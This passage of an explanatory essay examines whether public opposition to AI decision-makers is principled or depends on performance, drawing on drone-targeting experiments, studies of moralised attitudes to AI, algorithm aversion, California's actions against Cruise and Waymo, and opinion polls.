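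The researchers varied what participants read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. When the story gave no figures, 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. The researchers reported the other results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the autonomous drone in two groups. Multiplying the odds at 7 per cent (7 to 93) by each ratio in turn gives an approximate share for every group.

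| Risk of hitting civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | – | 7% |
| Same for both drones | 2.0 | 13% |
| Somewhat higher with a human pilot | 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher with a human pilot | 1.2 (could be chance) | 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy therefore changed most people's choice, and a larger one changed few more. Roughly a third still wanted the human pilot even after reading that he was much more likely to kill civilians. Some may have been unwilling to trade human control for fewer deaths, and others may not have believed the figures.

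Part of the original reluctance came from a belief that the autonomous drone was less accurate. The researchers asked another 300 people to estimate the risks, and on average they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. So most of the people who at first rejected the autonomous drone probably thought they were choosing the safer weapon.

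Participants still preferred a human when the risks were equal, which suggests that they placed some value on human control itself. The weight w is the number of deaths under human control that someone treats as equivalent to one death caused by a machine. The typical participant's w was above 1 but low enough for a modest advantage for the machine to outweigh it.

The philosophers' objections to autonomous weapons affected support less than accuracy did. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not increase support for the autonomous drone, even though 57 per cent of people in a separate survey thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for its mistakes. In the same survey, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a human, but 41 per cent thought killing by a program was less ethical.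 One participant wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs to be done by human hands".

When the researchers contacted 836 of the original participants a month later, those more concerned about dignity tended to have chosen the piloted drone. But many seem to have set this concern aside when the human pilot was more dangerous to civilians. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of opponents of autonomous weapons said the weapons would "cross a moral line". The experiment suggests that many people who say this would accept the weapons if they spared civilians, though the poll also covered countries that the experiment did not.

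The study's design made it easier to approve the autonomous drone, because the commander was going to attack the village either way and choosing the human pilot could not avoid the use of force. The same sort of side-by-side comparison made Bartels's students favour the official who acted. Participants might have been less willing to approve the autonomous drone if they could have called off the attack.

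Rosendorf and Smetana later repeated the test with Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. The type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China.

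Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons may not last if the weapons become more accurate than people, because the public will then support them. This conclusion assumes that the public will learn about the improvement and believe it. In the experiment, all participants received the figures from a source that wasn't selling weapons.

### Opponents who say that nothing would persuade them

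The psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent were opposed. Most opponents gave answers typical of protected values, saying that their view did not depend on the consequences or on how much of the activity took place, and that the same rule should hold everywhere.

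An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported this result for only three of the four uses of AI studied: AI art, AI companions and AI in the law. Using human artists does not cause deaths, so there is little reason to expect opponents of AI art to care about its benefits. The result for legal AI is a better guide than the one for AI art to how people will react to machine judges.

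People who objected to one use also tended to object to the others, which de Mello and colleagues interpret as a general moral feeling about AI. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that Americans object far more to AI clergy than to AI clerks, because someone who strongly dislikes AI may oppose it in most jobs, while someone who mildly dislikes it may oppose it only in the clergy.

To check whether these attitudes affected behaviour, the researchers then recruited some of the same people again, 75 or 573 days later, for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42 per cent less. That is impressive evidence of sincerity, because most studies of protected values last a single session and don't ask anyone to give anything up. But the people who refused the AI mostly harmed their own results, so it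 doesn't follow that they would also refuse it for a stranger with an undiagnosed cancer.

Opponents mostly gave practical reasons, even when they had said that practical benefits would not change their view. Someone who says that software makes too many mistakes may therefore still object after the mistakes stop. Stated reasons may also be misleading in the drone experiment, where many participants explained their choice by saying that a human would identify civilians better. But most choices in that experiment changed with the risk, so accuracy must have mattered to many of the people who mentioned it.

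The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the study, emphasises that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud. He says this in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), which accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable in principle and asks whether it is reasonable given what people know about AI. A firm minority can still have a lot of political influence, especially if nobody else cares much about who decides disability claims.

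### Do these results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers counted different groups of people. Suppose 30 people in 100 oppose a use of AI, and 18 of those 30 say nothing would change their minds. De Mello and colleagues, counting only the opponents, would correctly report that most of them are immovable. A team that asked all 100 people could see support rise from 70 to 82 per cent when AI improved, so it would also be right to report that opposition fades.

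The questions also differ. People who were asked whether their view would change if AI were beneficial had to predict their own reaction without knowing what the benefit was, whereas participants in the drone experiment had a particular attack to consider and a figure for the risk. None of the three teams showed good evidence that AI would save lives to people who had said nothing would persuade them, and then asked them again. Baron and Leshner's experiments suggest that some of these people would change their answer and more would not, but those experiments were about other values.

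Another problem is that a researcher can declare the AI better, but a city council or hospital has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a patient cares only about avoiding harm, and her doctor makes a harmful error in 10 of every 1,000 cases. A company says its software makes 5, but she thinks the true number is 20 if the company is wrong. If she gives the company a 50 per cent chance of being right, she expects 12.5 errors from the software and keeps the doctor. She would switch only if she thought the claim was more than two-thirds likely to be true.

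Her opposition depends entirely on performance, but company announcements would not change her mind, so an interviewer might wrongly record her as opposed on principle. An independent check like the insurers' study of Waymo could persuade her where a lower error rate reported by the company would not. Advocates of machine decisions may therefore gain more from opening their data than from another small improvement in the product.

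Answers to hypothetical questions can also overstate acceptance. Riley warned in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* that people may become less comfortable when automation begins and they have more at stake. The survey did not ask participants about their own occupations. A hospital clerk who is happy for software to replace bakers may change her mind about automation when it replaces clerks.

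### A test with judges and weapons

A newer experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, should separate some of these explanations. Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a plan in May to survey about 1,500 American adults, half about AI judges and half about autonomous weapons. Within each half, some would read about an AI that acts alone and others about one whose decisions a human authorises or can override.

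Participants first choose between the human system and the AI when the plan states no difference in results. They then consider a series of improvements:

1. The AI does 1 per cent better than people, then 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent.
2. Anyone who still refuses at 30 per cent sees improvements of 40, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.
3. The smallest improvement a person accepts is their switching point.
4. Someone who refuses every improvement is a never-switcher.

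Participants go through the series once for each of three kinds of benefit. For judges, these are public safety, equal treatment of different groups, and lower costs. The strictest never-switchers refuse the AI at every level of all three benefits.

If people treat human judgment as a sacred value, more of them should reject AI however much it cuts costs than however much it improves public safety, because trading a sacred value for money is taboo, while trading it for safety is a tragic choice between two such values. Comparing an AI that acts alone with one that a human can override matters even more. If most people who would never switch to the first would accept the second, they were defending human authority. If they still refuse, they object to machine judgment even when a person can overrule it.

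Chan and Kurtis also test whether people will pay to back up their answers. They set aside $100 for a group that opposes the AI in question, and participants can cancel, halve, keep, increase or double the donation. Participants who keep it unchanged can earn a 75-cent bonus, while those who cancel or double it get no bonus. The computer carries out only one randomly chosen participant's decision, so the sums are small. For AI judges, the money goes to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which people may support for reasons that have little to do with AI.

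The survey was due to finish at the end of May 2026, but Chan and Kurtis do not appear to have published any results yet. The results may undercount never-switchers, because a rising series can nudge people to switch, as in the survey on paying for kidneys.

### Why a machine's victims attract more attention

Outside a survey, people rarely see the deaths on both sides of the comparison. In the city where machines cut road deaths from 100 to 20, the public can see the names and photographs of the 20 people killed and the grief of their relatives, but the 80 who lived don't know that they would otherwise have died. Kelsey Piper begins her defence of driverless cars in The Argument with a cyclist killed by a truck six blocks from her home. She didn't hear about it at the time because such deaths are too common to make much news.

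The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick girl but hardly react when a hospital's decline causes deaths nobody can trace. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 2007 by letting people donate part of a $5 payment to fight hunger. Those who read about a girl called Rokia gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Researchers who repeated the experiment with more participants in 2023 found no such difference, so the effect on donations may be weak or unreliable. Driverless cars have a more basic problem, because newspapers can report a crash that a robotaxi caused but not one that it prevented.

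Seeing a machine make a mistake also damages trust in it more than seeing a person make the same mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, and could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model work and seen it make errors were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

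The same three researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A little human control might therefore make a machine more acceptable without making it much less accurate. Aversion is also not universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Their participants mostly had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain the difference.

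The option of human control can also change whom people blame. Arnestad and colleagues found in 2024 that people strongly prefer self-driving cars that let the driver take over. After a crash, this option led people to blame the machine less, even when the driver could not have taken over in time. A manufacturer could exploit this by adding a steering wheel that doesn't make the car safer.

In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people demanded extremely high levels of safety before they would use driverless cars. They traced this to algorithm aversion and to most people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car that is only safer than the average driver seem like a step down. The researchers found both biases hard to correct, and suggested that the industry might do better to stress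 benefits other than safety.

In a 2019 survey in China, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. By the company's figures, Waymo's cars meet that standard for injuries, at about five and a half times as safe. Even a driver who believes she is twice as safe as average should expect to cause almost three times as many injuries as a Waymo. These demands could therefore delay machines for years without being objections in principle, since a good enough machine would eventually satisfy them.

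### Cruise and Waymo in California

Two decisions by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) show what can happen when a machine makes a frightening mistake. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Within days Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business. A crash that a human driver started had helped to end a robotaxi programme, though nobody would suspend human driving because of a hit-and-run.

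But overreaction to a vivid injury doesn't fully explain the case. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because regulators said the company had at first not shown them the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal government. Regulators who can't trust a company's account of one crash have good reason to doubt its statistics on the others, much like the patient who doubts the software company.

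The DMV's action against Waymo was narrower. On November 11, 2026, it barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

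The state acted without a death, so it was not responding to an identified victim. The DMV was worried that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo had already recalled its cars over the same problem and halted freeway rides once before in 2026. An error that returns after a repair suggests that the company does not fully understand it. However, human drivers also crash into work zones, so the relevant comparison is how often each does so.

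Waymo then paused its freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause probably leads to very few extra deaths. If a quarter of the roughly 200 million miles that Waymo drives each year were on freeways (an invented share), human drivers covering those 50 million miles would cause about one death every two years at the national rate. A similar pause would be far more harmful if machines did a tenth of American driving.

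KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, though the company could keep carrying passengers on city streets. The state's opposition is based on performance, because a state that objected to driverless cars on principle would have no reason to set conditions for their return.

### What people say and what they ride in

Polls about AI in general suggest more moral unease than the DMV's decision does. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI*, a survey published in July 2026, found that 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But 65.9 per cent agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits. At least a quarter must have agreed with both, and respondents overall slightly preferred pursuing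 AI's potential benefits, so people can evidently believe AI will cross such boundaries and still want its benefits.

Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports that 36 per cent of 1,000 people polled in early 2025 considered AI more immoral than moral. Only 8 per cent called it extremely immoral, and the largest group, 39 per cent, chose the midpoint. The question did not mention any particular use, and people distinguish sharply between uses. In Eriksson's *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 587 Americans judged 100 uses and rated decisions about launching nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi have agreed should stay under human control, the least acceptable.

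The American Automobile Association found in early 2025 that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a driverless car, and that 13 per cent would trust one, up from 9 per cent a year before. Most of them had never had the chance to ride in one, because robotaxis operated in only a few cities.

People who live alongside driverless taxis seem to have warmed to them. Polls by GrowSF, a San Francisco political group, found that 44 per cent of the city's voters supported them in September 2023 and 67 per cent in July 2025. Support rose even though a notorious accident between the two polls injured someone and led to Cruise's withdrawal. GrowSF itself supports driverless taxis, which is a reason for some caution, and the polls can't show whether voters had read the safety data or just found the cars convenient.

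Use of Waymo's robotaxis has also grown, from about 250,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2025 to more than half a million by November 2026, as Fortune reported that month. Some of this growth comes from opening in new cities. People who choose a robotaxi may never have objected to one, and they can order one without changing their minds about human authority.

People will find it harder to gain trust in machine judges through experience than in self-driving cars. A nervous passenger can try one short ride and then go back to human drivers, and a pedestrian can watch the cars stop at a crossing. Someone whose disability appeal was decided by a machine could not have a human judge decide the same case to see who was right, and neighbours would learn little from the result. Even if the machine made fewer mistakes, most people would have to rely on the agency's word for it, and the agency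 would also want to clear its backlog.
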